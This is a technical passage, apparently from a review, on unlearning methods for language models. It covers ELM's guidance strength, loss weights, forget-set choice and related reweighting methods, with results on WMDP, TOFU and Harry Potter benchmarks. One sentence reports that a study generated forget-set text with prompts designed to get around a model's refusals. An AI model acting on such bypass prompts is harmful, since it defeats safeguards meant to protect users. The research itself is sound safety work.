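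A random vector is also a weak baseline. The novice prompt's probabilities alone, without dividing by the expert's, would be a more informative one. None of the ablations includes this comparison, so they don't show how much the ratio adds beyond imitating a novice.

Gandikota and colleagues also varied the weights of the losses on Llama-3-8B. Raising the erase weight from 0.5 to 1.5 cut the biology score from 43 to 34 percent and left MMLU at 62. Raising the fluency weight from zero to 1 reduced perplexity from 22.3 to 7.9, but at 1.5 perplexity rose to 12.0. Training full layers of Zephyr instead of low-rank adapters cut the biology score to 25.4 percent, but MMLU fell to 45.2 and MT-Bench to 3.4, compared with an MT-Bench score of 7.1 for the adapters. Much of ELM's ability to preserve other knowledge thus depends on limiting how much of the model it can change.

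### Why the largest models stayed fluent

On the two largest models, the fluency loss made little difference. Without it, perplexity went from 4.8 to 5.1 on Qwen2.5-32B and from 4.8 to 4.3 on Llama-3-70B. Their biology scores improved slightly, to 32.7 and 32.1 percent. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that larger models have more precise internal classifiers, so the erase loss alone gives them a good target.

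The experiments did not measure how well any of the models classify. If the explanation is right, larger models should also lose more of the concept and less of everything else, but the scores show neither. Without the fluency loss, ELM removed about 87 percent of the two large models' advantage over guessing on biology, in the middle of the 82 to 91 percent range for the four smaller models. The large models lost 2.0 points on MMLU, about the same as Zephyr and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This is not a clean test of the explanation, because the large models started with more knowledge to remove.

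The number of layers after the adapters may also matter. Gandikota and colleagues kept the adapters on layers 4 to 7 throughout, which leaves 24 later layers in Zephyr and 72 in Llama-3-70B. The larger model therefore has more opportunity to turn altered activations back into ordinary text. Larger models may also be better at continuing from an unfamiliar half-finished answer, which the fluency loss trains a model to do.

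Training a large model on the random erase target without the fluency loss would help separate these explanations. If its text stayed fluent, the classifier's quality could not be the reason. Another test would be to sample directly from the tilted distributions of several models in one family, before any training, and see whether the text improves with size.

### Harry Potter

In their Harry Potter experiments, Gandikota and colleagues used Llama-2-7B Chat, as Eldan and Russinovich had. They expanded an existing set of two-option questions to four options. The team used Who's Harry Potter as published and trained RMU themselves.

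| Method | Harry Potter questions | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4 | 47.0 | 3.6 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 58.6 | 43.1 | 3.4 |
| RMU | 51.0 | 44.2 | 3.7 |
| ELM | 38.3 | 45.3 | 3.4 |

ELM removes the most knowledge and does the least damage to MMLU, though its score of 38.3 percent on questions about the novels is still well above guessing. The RMU result needs caution because RMU did much worse with the extracts that ELM used, so Gandikota and colleagues gave it a different copy of the novels. They acknowledge that a more thorough search of its settings might change the result. Who's Harry Potter had almost eliminated familiarity with the books on its developers' own sentence-completion test, but it scores 58.6 percent here, which shows that a completion test can miss much of the knowledge that remains.

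*OBLIVIATE* repeats the comparison on the same base model and finds a much smaller effect. ELM lowered accuracy on four-option questions from 37.6 to 33.9 percent, the same score as Who's Harry Potter. On two-option questions, accuracy was 62.1 percent before ELM and 62.2 percent after. The original model's 37.6 percent is far below the 66.4 percent that Gandikota and colleagues measured, so the questions or the scoring must differ. When the original model scores this low, there is little room for any method to show an effect.

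The same experiment measured the probability the model gave to the actual text of the novels. This probability, summed over the tokens of an average passage, fell by 46 percent under ELM and by 16 percent under Who's Harry Potter. ELM made the text much less likely without reducing the model's ability to choose between two answers about the books.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Gandikota and colleagues list worse performance on adjacent subjects as one of ELM's limitations. In their tests on Zephyr, ELM slightly lowered accuracy on the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous ones, but by less than RMU did.

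Zhu and colleagues found larger losses when they ran ELM on Mistral-7B-Instruct with WMDP's own biology texts. The WMDP biology score fell from 67.5 to 32.3 percent, but college biology also fell from 72.9 to 46.3, college medicine from 57.8 to 41.0, and MMLU as a whole from 59.6 to 50.0. Even school-level arithmetic fell from 50.2 to 41.6. When they targeted cybersecurity instead, accuracy on MMLU's computer security questions fell from 66.0 to 43.0 percent.

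The retain set in these runs was WikiText, which contains little college biology. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other methods used WikiText too. RMU reached 30.9 percent on WMDP biology and kept college biology at 60.4 percent. Representation Rerouting, which turns activations on forget-set text away from their original direction, did better on both, with 28.0 percent on WMDP biology and 69.7 percent on college biology.

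In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) studied eleven narrower concepts, including Harry Potter, guns, uranium and baseball. They asked open-ended questions and had another language model grade the answers. For each concept, they also asked about similar ones, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the target was Harry Potter. The figures below are percentages of the original model's accuracy.

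| Model and method | Target concept | Similar concepts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 |

ELM erased more than RMU on the smaller model and less on the larger one, but on both it did more damage to similar concepts. This damage barely shows in MMLU scores on Llama. Gur-Arieh and colleagues were promoting their own method, PISCES, which edits weights directly and beat both ELM and RMU in this comparison. But they tried about 100 settings for each method and concept, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation than in most comparisons of this kind. A stronger objection is that their forget sets were small. Each was a single Wikipedia article, which ELM's training repeated at least 40 times, so its adapter had few examples to learn where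 a concept ends.

### Answers that sound like refusals

Gandikota and colleagues print six answers that the finished Zephyr model gave to hazardous questions without any adversarial text. In four of the answers, the model calls the subject dangerous or asks to change it. When asked how two families of viruses differ, it says "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant" and then calls the subject "too dangerous to pursue". The first part could pass for a novice's guess, but the second is closer to a refusal and probably comes from the change-of-subject sentence in the fluency training.

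The other two answers go off topic. One responds to a question about a bacterial infection with a monologue on herpes and debt, and the other responds to a question about cloning a virus with a list of doubtful quotations from Churchill, Einstein and others. Their sentences are mostly grammatical, which helps lower perplexity, but a user would notice at once that something was wrong. Six examples are too few to establish how common each kind of answer is, but they suggest that ELM's lower perplexity on Zephyr reflects readable sentences more than sensible answers.

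### The choice of forget set

Most concepts have no expert collection like WMDP's forget texts, so later researchers have tested whether cheaper texts are good enough. Zhu and colleagues made three kinds with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model. For the keyword set, the model listed key facts about a subject. For the textbook set, it divided the subject into ten fields and wrote chapters for readers from primary school to doctoral level, and the researchers kept the 20,000 longest sentences. For the filtered set, it picked relevant passages from two large text collections.

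Xu and colleagues retested these sets and added one that the model undergoing unlearning wrote itself, partly in response to prompts designed to get around its refusals. They argue that such text matches the model's knowledge more closely than text from another model. Both groups ran ELM on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scores 71 percent on biology and 47.2 percent on cybersecurity before unlearning. The table shows its scores afterward.

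| Forget set | Biology, Xu and colleagues | Biology, Zhu and colleagues | Cybersecurity, Xu | Cybersecurity, Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP's own texts | 32.2 | 56.7 | 27.1 | 28.4 |
| Textbook | 60.2 | 45.0 | 45.3 | 35.9 |
| Keyword | 65.5 | 51.3 | 46.3 | 35.2 |
| Filtered | 68.8 | 39.6 | 46.3 | 45.5 |
| Written by the model itself | 29.3 | – | 33.9 | – |

Xu and colleagues found that the keyword and filtered sets leave cybersecurity knowledge almost intact, and that only WMDP's own texts and the set written by the model reduce it much. The model-written set does best on biology, but MMLU falls to 57.3, compared with 61.6 for WMDP's texts. It does less well on cybersecurity, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the model's weaker knowledge of that subject, which makes its texts less accurate.

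The two groups agree that the forget set matters a great deal, but they disagree about which is best for biology. WMDP's own texts are the worst of the four for Zhu and colleagues and easily the best of the same four for Xu and colleagues, who report following the same settings. Zhu and colleagues averaged the results from their three best settings, which they ranked by giving equal weight to forgetting and to other abilities. The result in the original ELM paper, 32.2 percent on biology with MMLU at 61.6, would have ranked far above their own 56.7 percent by that rule, so they evidently never found it in their search.

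The first row of Xu and colleagues' results matches the original paper to within a tenth of a point on all three benchmarks, closer than a new training run would usually come. They may have tested the released model or reused its scores. If so, the row reflects Gandikota and colleagues' settings as well as their texts, and the contrast with the rows below may exaggerate the effect of the forget set. The ELM accuracies for WMDP in *OBLIVIATE* are identical to the original ones, so they don't count as a replication either. That leaves Zhu and colleagues' runs as the clearest independent test of ELM on WMDP. On biology, these runs either erased much less than the original or did much more damage to related knowledge.

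Training time may be part of the reason. *OBLIVIATE* reports that ELM took about 23 hours (82,422 seconds) to unlearn the WMDP subjects on Zephyr, while RMU took two minutes. Xu and colleagues list nine combinations of loss weights for ELM, all with adapters of rank 64 instead of the original 4. When each run takes nearly a day, few researchers will try many more settings than that, so a method that needs careful tuning will look worse in other people's comparisons than in its developers' own.

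## Choosing the strength of the guidance

An ELM run can take most of a day, so a developer can't try many settings and needs a starting point. The guidance strength η determines what the model learns on forget-set text. The worked examples so far used η = 1, while Gandikota and colleagues trained their models with η = 500.

### What η does to the target

The target's logits are $v+\eta(v_+-v_-)$, so each unit of η adds the gap between the two prompted logits once more. To see the effect on probabilities, write $r_i$ for the probability of token $i$ under the novice prompt divided by its probability under the expert prompt. For any two tokens,

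$$\frac{p^*(i)}{p^*(j)}=\frac{p(i)}{p(j)}\left(\frac{r_i}{r_j}\right)^{\eta}$$

The base model's odds count once in the target, and the ratios count η times. In the three-token example, the technical term is six times as likely as the expression of doubt under the base model, and each unit of η divides those odds by 24. The last column of the table shows how far the target has moved, measured by the KL divergence from the target to the base model.

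| η | Technical term | Ordinary word | Doubt | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.29 |
| 10 | below 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.25 |

The ordinary word is what a novice would most likely say. Its probability rises until η is about 1 and then falls. Just below η = 1.9, the expression of doubt becomes more likely than the ordinary word, although the novice prompt gives doubt a probability of only 0.3 and the ordinary word 0.5. This happens because doubt has the higher ratio, 6 against 3.33, and as η grows, all the probability goes to the token with the highest ratio. If the model always chose expressions of doubt, it would hedge in every sentence. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the token with the highest ratio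 may make no sense in context. Strong guidance can therefore produce strange text even when both prompts work as intended.

The text also becomes less varied, as Ho and Salimans found with images. *Improving Text Style Transfer using Masked Diffusion Language Models with Inference-time Scaling* (2025) describes the same trade-off between diversity and fidelity in language models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right.

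At η = 500, a difference of 1 percent between two tokens' ratios changes their odds by a factor of 145. A token that the base model considers a trillion times less likely than another would still become the more likely of the two if its ratio were 6 percent higher. Text sampled from such a distribution should be close to gibberish, yet ELM's output is mostly grammatical. The fluency loss trains on text sampled from the tilted distribution, and that text must have been fairly readable, because training on it made the output more readable. The implementation may therefore scale the logits differently from the printed formula, restrict the candidate tokens or use a weaker η for sampling, so 500 may not be a sensible value for the formula as printed.

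Values of η aren't comparable between prompts either, because η always appears multiplied by $v_+-v_-$. If a rewritten pair of prompts doubles every logit difference, halving η gives the same target. The KL divergence is a better way to compare strengths.

On multiple-choice tests, strong guidance can push the score below chance. Suppose the base model gives the right letter a probability of 0.7 and each of the three wrong letters 0.1. The right letter gets 0.8 under the expert prompt and 0.4 under the novice prompt, and the wrong letters share the rest equally. The ratio of novice to expert probability is then 0.5 for the right letter and 3 for each wrong one. At η = 1 the right letter is still slightly ahead, but above η = 1.09 it becomes the least likely. The model would score zero on questions like this, because the reweighting uses the model's knowledge of the right answer to make that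 answer less likely. ELM's trained models score around 30 percent on biology, so they don't seem to reproduce the formula's target on such questions.

### Small probabilities and the plausibility cutoff

Extreme ratios often occur for rare tokens, because language models estimate small probabilities poorly. A token with a one-in-a-billion probability in some kind of context almost never appears there in training. If the model underestimates that probability by a factor of a thousand, the average cross-entropy rises by less than 0.00000001, so training hardly corrects the error.

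Rounding adds more noise. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Rounding two logits of that size can change their difference by up to 0.125, which becomes 62.5 when multiplied by η = 500.

The stray token from the earlier example receives about 5 percent of the probability at η = 1, 59 percent at η = 2 and 97 percent at η = 3.

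*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports an extreme case of this problem. The method improves a large language model's text by favouring tokens with a high ratio of the large model's probability to that of a small model from the same family. The score is this ratio alone, with no base probability to limit it, so it ranks tokens as ELM's formula does when η is very large. After a prompt that should continue with "1961", "NetMessage" had the highest ratio, about 37,500, because the large model gave it a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small one 8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

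Their remedy is to consider only tokens that the large model finds plausible. With $p$ for the large model's probabilities, a token $i$ stays in the running only if

$$p(i\mid x_{<t})\ge\alpha\max_j p(j\mid x_{<t})$$

The experiments used an α of 0.1, so a token needed at least a tenth of the top token's probability to pass the cutoff. Removing this cutoff from a run with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL raised perplexity from 17.8 to about 200,000 and lowered the text's similarity to human writing from 0.92 to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1.

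ELM could apply the same test to the base model's probabilities. In the three-token example, the threshold would be 0.06, which keeps all three tokens and excludes the stray one at any η. But if the base model gives one token more than 91 percent, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so the cutoff leaves only that token. Li, Holtzman and colleagues consider this an advantage because it lets the model complete "unic" as "unicorn", but it is a serious problem for unlearning. If the base model gives "Hermione" 95 percent after "His best friends were Ron and", the model will still output "Hermione" however large η is. A smaller α would help. So would computing the threshold from the novice-prompted probabilities, if the novice prompt makes the model less certain.

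The cutoff matters less when the formula starts from a full distribution. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) used classifier-free guidance, also with α = 0.1, to make chat models follow a developer's instructions more reliably. Guidance improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on most benchmarks, and the cutoff added only modest gains. In classifier-free guidance, an implausible token starts with a low probability and needs a large ratio to become likely, whereas in contrastive decoding all tokens start equal. ELM's formula works like classifier-free guidance at η = 1 and becomes more like contrastive decoding as η grows, so it needs the cutoff most when η is large.

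In the same experiments, guidance had little or no benefit on a Llama model that had already been trained further on pairs of good and bad answers. A strength that suits one model may therefore do nothing for another. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that few developers use this kind of guidance when running large language models, so there is also little practical experience to draw on. That paper's method, which uses the difference between two prompts to weight tokens during training, also had the outlier problem, because two common ways of normalising the weights were sensitive to extreme values. The paper therefore uses histogram equalisation, which spreads the weights evenly whatever their original scale.

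### The smallest change that forgets enough

George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, give the strength of a tilt a more precise meaning. They unlearn concepts in image generators, with a separate model that scores how much evidence of the concept a picture contains. Among all distributions whose average score $E$ is at most some limit $\delta$, they look for the one closest to the original:

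$$\min_p\ \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ \mathbb{E}_p[E(x)]\le\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p^*(x)\propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}$$

The solution is a tilted distribution, and β is the Lagrange multiplier for the limit. β is zero if the base model already meets the limit, and it rises as the limit gets stricter. The same β applies to all prompts because the limit applies to the average over prompts.

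The same argument applies to text. If $E(x)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between a text's probability under the expert prompt and its probability under the novice prompt, then $e^{-\beta E(x)}$ is ELM's factor, with β as η. George and colleagues don't allow their score to be negative, as this logarithm can be, but the result still holds as long as the reweighted probabilities can be scaled to sum to one. ELM's target for whole texts is therefore the smallest change to the base model that brings the average of $E(x)$, the evidence of expertise, down to a given limit, and the choice of η sets that limit. ELM trains on a token-by-token version that only approximates this target.

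In the table above, tightening the limit from η = 1 to η = 3 lowers the figure for the technical term from 0.09 to 0.0003, but it also doubles the KL divergence, mostly by making the text more doubtful.

*TILDE* also has a threshold that avoids this drift. A picture whose score is below the threshold gets no penalty, so harmless pictures keep their original probabilities relative to one another. A developer could do the same with tokens by lowering only those that the expert prompt makes more likely, much as Eldan and Russinovich's ReLU does. This would also avoid boosting the stray token. In the three-token example, the probabilities would be 0.27, 0.55 and 0.18 at η = 1. As η grows, they approach 0, 0.75 and 0.25, the base model's proportions without the technical term.

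This would make large values of η much safer, but the novice prompt would no longer raise the probability of words that a novice would prefer. At a large η, every token that the expert prompt makes even slightly more likely would also disappear, including harmless ones, unless the threshold leaves some margin. The mathematics carries over to language models, but the experimental results may not, because George and colleagues tested their method only on images.

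### Changing the strength without retraining

Alignment training has a strength setting of its own, a penalty on moving away from the original model. Comparing several values normally means training a model for each one. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, avoid this with a method called DeRa. They train one aligned model and combine its logits with those of the model before alignment, called the reference:

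$$v_{\text{ref}}+\lambda\,(v_{\text{aligned}}-v_{\text{ref}})$$

Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model and 1 the aligned one. Values above 1 go beyond anything in the training.

To test the approximation, Liu and colleagues also trained separate models at the corresponding strengths. The models summarised Reddit posts, with λ between 0.5 and 10, and another language model judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa's results generally matched those of the retrained models, even above λ = 1. The comparison also showed that the original aligned model had stayed too close to the reference.

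High values of λ still damaged the text. When asked how to make a fake credit card, Zephyr gave steps at λ = 0 and a warning at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still warned the user, but its words ran together. In another test, a model had to turn a list of arguments into prose. It did this well at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and added stray symbols.

The same trick works for ELM. If an adapter reproduces the target exactly at some strength $\eta_0$, the adapted model's log-probabilities differ from the base model's by $\eta_0\log r$ plus a constant, and multiplying that difference by λ gives exactly the target for strength $\lambda\eta_0$. For an adapter trained at η = 1, setting λ to 0.5 produces the η = 0.5 row of the table. This takes two runs of the model per token, one with the adapter and one without, instead of the three that direct reweighting needs. A real adapter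 fits its target imperfectly, and λ multiplies the errors too, so weakening an adapter this way is safer than strengthening it.

Because DeRa takes extra computation, Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find promising strengths on validation data and then retraining only at those strengths. They also tried averaging the two models' weights, which needs only one model run per token but gave worse results.

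### ELM's loss weights

When Gandikota and colleagues varied η on Zephyr, lower values weakened both the erasure and the effect on general benchmarks. They also varied each of the three loss weights on Llama-3-8B, keeping the other two at 1. The table gives the accuracy on WMDP biology (in percent) and the perplexity of the model's text for every weight they tried.

| Value | Erase: biology | Erase: perplexity | Retain: biology | Retain: perplexity | Fluency: biology | Fluency: perplexity |
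|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 7.1 | 25 | 9.2 | 28 | 22.3 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 12.5 | 31 | 10.4 | 34 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 37 | 7.9 | 37 | 7.9 | 37 | 7.9 |
| 1.5 | 34 | 9.8 | 38 | 10.7 | 39 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 35 | 8.8 | 37 | 9.3 | 35 | 11.6 |

MMLU was 24 percent without the retain loss and between 61 and 63 percent in every other run. Raising each weight from 0 to 0.5 produces most of its effect. A retain weight of 0.5 looks better than the standard 1, since it lowers the biology score by six points and MMLU by one. Perplexity varies with no clear pattern, so a difference of two or three points probably means little. The main result for this model, with MMLU at 57.2 and perplexity at 4.5, is unlike any of these runs, so other settings probably differed as well.

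Raising η and raising the erase weight both seem to strengthen the unlearning, but η sets the target, while the loss weights affect how closely the model matches it. If the forget and retain sets did not overlap and the adapters could represent any change, long enough training would reach the same result with any positive weights. In practice, the adapters have limited capacity and some contexts appear in both sets, so lowering one loss can raise the other.

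For a context that appears equally often in both sets, equal weights at η = 1 give the technical term a probability of 0.34, as calculated earlier. Raising η without limit lowers this only to 0.30, because half of the combined target still comes from the base model, which gives the term 0.6, and it raises the expression of doubt to 0.55. Tripling the erase weight at η = 1 instead lowers the technical term to 0.21 and leaves the ordinary word the most likely of the three.

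The erase loss is a poor way to compare values of η, because its minimum is the target's entropy, which changes with η. In the three-token example, the minimum is 1.04 at η = 0.5, 0.90 at η = 1 and 0.64 at η = 3, so a model trained at η = 3 could have a lower loss than one trained at a smaller η and still fit its target less closely. Subtracting the entropy leaves the KL divergence between the target and the model, which can be compared across values of η. A run that stops before ELM's sudden drop in knowledge can also look like a run with a low η.

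### Choosing η on held-out data

Most of the search can happen before any training, because the base model and the two prompts fully determine the target.

1. Set aside passages and questions that training will not use, some about the concept, some about its closest neighbours and some about other subjects. Keep a separate set of questions for the final evaluation, since the winning setting will look better than it is on the questions that selected it.
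2. Decide the limits in advance. Accuracy on the concept might have to be close to 25 percent, and accuracy on neighbouring subjects might fall by no more than two points. A concept score far below 25 percent means that η is too high.
3. Run the base model on this material without a prompt, with the expert prompt and with the novice prompt, and store the logits. Testing another η on the same texts then takes only arithmetic. With the formula as printed, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 are reasonable values to start with.
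4. For each value, calculate the accuracy on the concept questions and the KL divergence from the base model on each group of passages. If the divergence is large on neighbouring subjects, rewrite the prompts before adjusting η, because the erase and retain losses will conflict there.
5. Generate about a hundred answers at each η that meets the limit for the concept, with and without the plausibility cutoff, and read them.
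6. Choose the smallest η that meets the limit and gives readable text. If there is none, change the prompts or the cutoff.
7. Train an adapter at that η and compare its predictions with the target on the held-out passages. If the target was good and the model misses it, adjust the loss weights, the choice of layers or the length of training. If the model matches the target and still does badly on the questions about neighbouring subjects, mix its logits with the base model's to find out whether a weaker η would be enough, and retrain at that value.

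## Separate classifiers that reweight the next token

ELM's factor comes from a model's response to two prompts, so a developer can improve it only by rewording them. A separately trained scorer instead learns to recognize the class from labelled examples. The target probability for each candidate token is still the base model's probability times a factor. Researchers first built such scorers to control the tone or topic of generated text, and later adapted them to unlearning.

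### Predicting how a text will end

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wanted a language model to write text with some attribute $a$, such as a formal tone. For the next token $i$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(i\mid x_{<t},a)\propto p(i\mid x_{<t})\,P(a\mid x_{<t},i)$$

The base model supplies the first factor, and a small classifier supplies the second. The classifier takes an unfinished text and estimates the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. Yang and Klein trained it on every prefix of each labelled text, giving each prefix the label of the full text.

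Token-by-token tilting lacks this prediction. In the earlier two-token example, a text begins with "The" or "This", each with probability 0.5. A technical term follows "The" with probability 0.6 and "This" with probability 0.9. Suppose the attribute is that the text contains no technical term. A perfect predictor gives "The" a factor of 0.4 and "This" a factor of 0.1, so their probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, which are exactly their shares among the texts without a technical term. A filter that only blocks technical terms as they come up would leave both words at 0.5. Yang and Klein give a similar example from a test on the topic of space. The model wrote about a "mysterious ship", which then led to "Earth". Only "Earth" was on its list of space words.

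A guidance strength, which raises the factors to a power, fits badly into this scheme. Squaring the two factors gives 0.16 and 0.01, which raises the probability of "The" from 0.8 to 0.94. But every finished text either has a technical term or does not, so its factor is 0 or 1 and squaring doesn't change it. The correct probability of "The" is therefore still 0.8. Yang and Klein mention that a multiplier would strengthen the control, but they don't use one because it departs from Bayes' rule.

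They tested the method on GPT-2 with the first lines of the 154 couplets that end Shakespeare's sonnets. The model had to add a line that had the right metre and rhyme and ended a sentence. It succeeded 44 percent of the time with the classifier, against 21 percent for a fine-tuned model. PPLM, an earlier method that uses a classifier's gradients to change a model's activations, never succeeded. In translations from Spanish, the classifier raised an automated formality score from 0.41 to 0.48 and left the standard measure of translation quality at about 22. Rewriting the translations with a separate style model raised formality to 0.97, but the quality score fell below 10. The classifier changes the text less than rewriting does because each token's probability still depends on the base model.

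### Scoring the whole vocabulary at once

An ordinary classifier has to run once for every candidate token, and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Yang and Klein reduced the computation by scoring only the 200 tokens with the highest probability under the base model.

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid the problem with a small language model trained to write text of a stated class. Two runs, one with a code $c$ for the wanted class and one with $\bar c$ for the unwanted class, give its probabilities $s$ for every candidate. Bayes' rule turns them into the factor:

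$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{P(c)\,s(x\mid c)}{P(c)\,s(x\mid c)+P(\bar c)\,s(x\mid\bar c)},\qquad \tilde p(i\mid x_{<t})\propto p(i\mid x_{<t})\,P(c\mid x_{<t},i)^{\omega}$$

The exponent $\omega$ is the guidance strength. Unlike ELM's ratio, this factor cannot exceed 1, and it depends on the text so far. To see the difference, take the three-token example with the novice as the wanted class, equal priors and $\omega=1$. If the text so far reads very much like an expert's, the factors are nearly proportional to ELM's ratios, and the technical term falls from 0.6 to 0.09 as before. If the text so far is a hundred times more likely to have come from a novice than from an expert, all the factors are close to 1 and the technical term stays at 0.59. The correction therefore weakens once the text looks safe. This leaves harmless writing mostly unchanged, but an expert's answer could also get through after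 a long, innocent opening. Krause and colleagues reduce this effect by dividing the evidence by the length of the text, which they found made generation more robust.

They also address Ho and Salimans's warning that a classifier derived from a generative model is often worse than one trained to classify. They train their small model on a weighted sum of two losses, the usual next-token loss and a loss for identifying the class. Adding the second loss made the model better at classifying and worse at predicting text, which is reasonable because the model is only used for scoring.

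Using two codes also cancels what both classes have in common. When a model trained on film reviews wrote text itself, it turned other subjects into film reviews. When it scored another model's next tokens instead, it gave words like "cinematic" similar probabilities under both codes, so those words had little influence. It could then control the tone of continuations of book passages. The scorer had 345 million parameters and guided GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion. Generation took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 without guidance and 3.1 for PPLM. Krause and colleagues report that guidance made GPT2-XL significantly less toxic without making its language worse.

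Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tune one small model on desirable text and another on undesirable text. In terms of logits, their combination with the base model is

$$v+\alpha\,(v_{\text{expert}}-v_{\text{anti-expert}})$$

This method uses ELM's formula with two trained models in place of the two prompts. It outperformed earlier methods at reducing toxicity and controlling sentiment, in both automated and human evaluations. It needs only the base model's output, so small experts could steer the much larger GPT-3.

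### Subtracting a model that knows the forget set

An anti-expert trained on a forget set comes close to being an unlearning method. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, train an assistant model to know the forget set and nothing else, and then subtract its logits from the base model's. With $a$ for the assistant's probabilities, unlearning by logit difference (ULD) gives

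$$v_{\text{new}}=v-\alpha\,v_a,\qquad p_{\text{new}}(i\mid x)\propto\frac{p(i\mid x)}{a(i\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose the assistant gives "Hogwarts" 0.9 after "Harry went back to", and "London" and "bed" 0.05 each. The base probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 then become 0.10, 0.65 and 0.25 at $\alpha=1$. On retained subjects the assistant should give every token the same probability, and dividing by a constant changes nothing. The assistant's loss asks for both:

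$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[-\log a(y\mid x)\right]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_i\log a(i\mid x)\right]$$

Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Both terms have a lower bound, so training has an end point, unlike gradient ascent. Ji and colleagues add that the retain set no longer has to represent everything the base model knows, because an assistant that never learned a subject has nothing to subtract. This argument is incomplete because they build the assistant from the first 8 of the base model's 32 layers, plus its output layer and a LoRA adapter, and those layers were trained on all the other subjects. In their experiments, though, the loss on text the model should still handle well, but that was not in the retain set, stayed stable throughout training.

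Division also gives the largest boost to the tokens to which the assistant gives the lowest probability. If the assistant gave "London" 0.0999 and "bed" 0.0001, the final probability of "bed" would be above 0.99. Contrastive decoding had the same weakness without its cutoff. This may matter less in practice, since Block and colleagues, who reimplemented the method, got their best results without any cutoff.

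A model trained to make the right answer unlikely may give a false one instead. In one demonstration, the forget set was about Isaac Newton. After five passes through the training data, the combined model replied that Newton "was never born", then called him an English mathematician and physicist. After ten passes, it said that he was a fictional character. Its answers about Aristotle and Geoffrey Hinton stayed correct.

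On TOFU, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, ULD's forget quality was 0.99, 0.73 and 0.48 for removing 1, 5 and 10 percent of the authors. The benchmark's combined score for other abilities stayed at 0.62 in all three tests, while with NPO plus ordinary training on the retain set it fell to 0.57, 0.44 and 0.53. Ji and colleagues report this as "0% loss", but the combined score doesn't reflect some damage: in the largest removal, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on retained material fell from 98.2 to 85.9 percent. Each training pass took less than a third of the time that NPO needed.

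The Harry Potter test used a Mistral 7B model that was first fine-tuned on excerpts from the novels so that it reproduced them more closely. ULD then cut a measure of word-for-word overlap with the books from 8.02 to 0.67, slightly below the 0.74 measured before fine-tuning. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks fell from 66.9 to 66.85 percent with ULD, while the best NPO variant lost five points.

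These results depend on extra training data. Ji and colleagues added paraphrases of the forget set, so that the assistant would recognise a fact when it was reworded. They also added wrong answers to the same questions, on which the assistant should be indifferent. Without either addition, forget quality in the 10 percent test was 0.0000001 and the combined score fell to 0.53. With only the wrong answers, the combined score recovered but forget quality did not. Adding the same data to NPO made it worse. TOFU's questions have short answers that are easy to reword or falsify, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that creating such variants for other datasets can be hard. For virology, someone would also have to check that the procedures given as wrong answers are in fact wrong.

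### The ideal factor

Logit difference does not say how strong the subtraction should be. Temper-Then-Tilt, the method that Block and colleagues propose, derives the factor from a model of the training data. Suppose a share $\gamma$ of the data is forget data with distribution $p_f$, and the rest is retain data with distribution $p_r$. A base model that has learned the data perfectly then has the distribution

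$$p(x)=(1-\gamma)\,p_r(x)+\gamma\,p_f(x)$$

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given text came from the retain data is

$$f^*(x)=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,p_r(x)}{p(x)}\qquad\text{so}\qquad p(x)\,f^*(x)=(1-\gamma)\,p_r(x)\propto p_r(x)$$

At a strength of 1, multiplying the base model's distribution by this probability therefore recovers the retained distribution exactly. Unlearning then means training a classifier to tell retain text from forget text, which is a standard problem with a well-defined loss.

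The classifier is a small layer on top of the frozen base model, which produces a vector of activations for each token in the context. Block and colleagues average these vectors and pass the result through two thin matrices and a sigmoid function, which maps each value to between 0 and 1. The output is one number per vocabulary token, the estimated probability that the context followed by that token is retain text. One run of the base model therefore gives both its own logits and all the factors. During training, only the number for the actual next token counts towards the loss. The layer has 2.65 million parameters, about 0.03 percent of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in their experiments.

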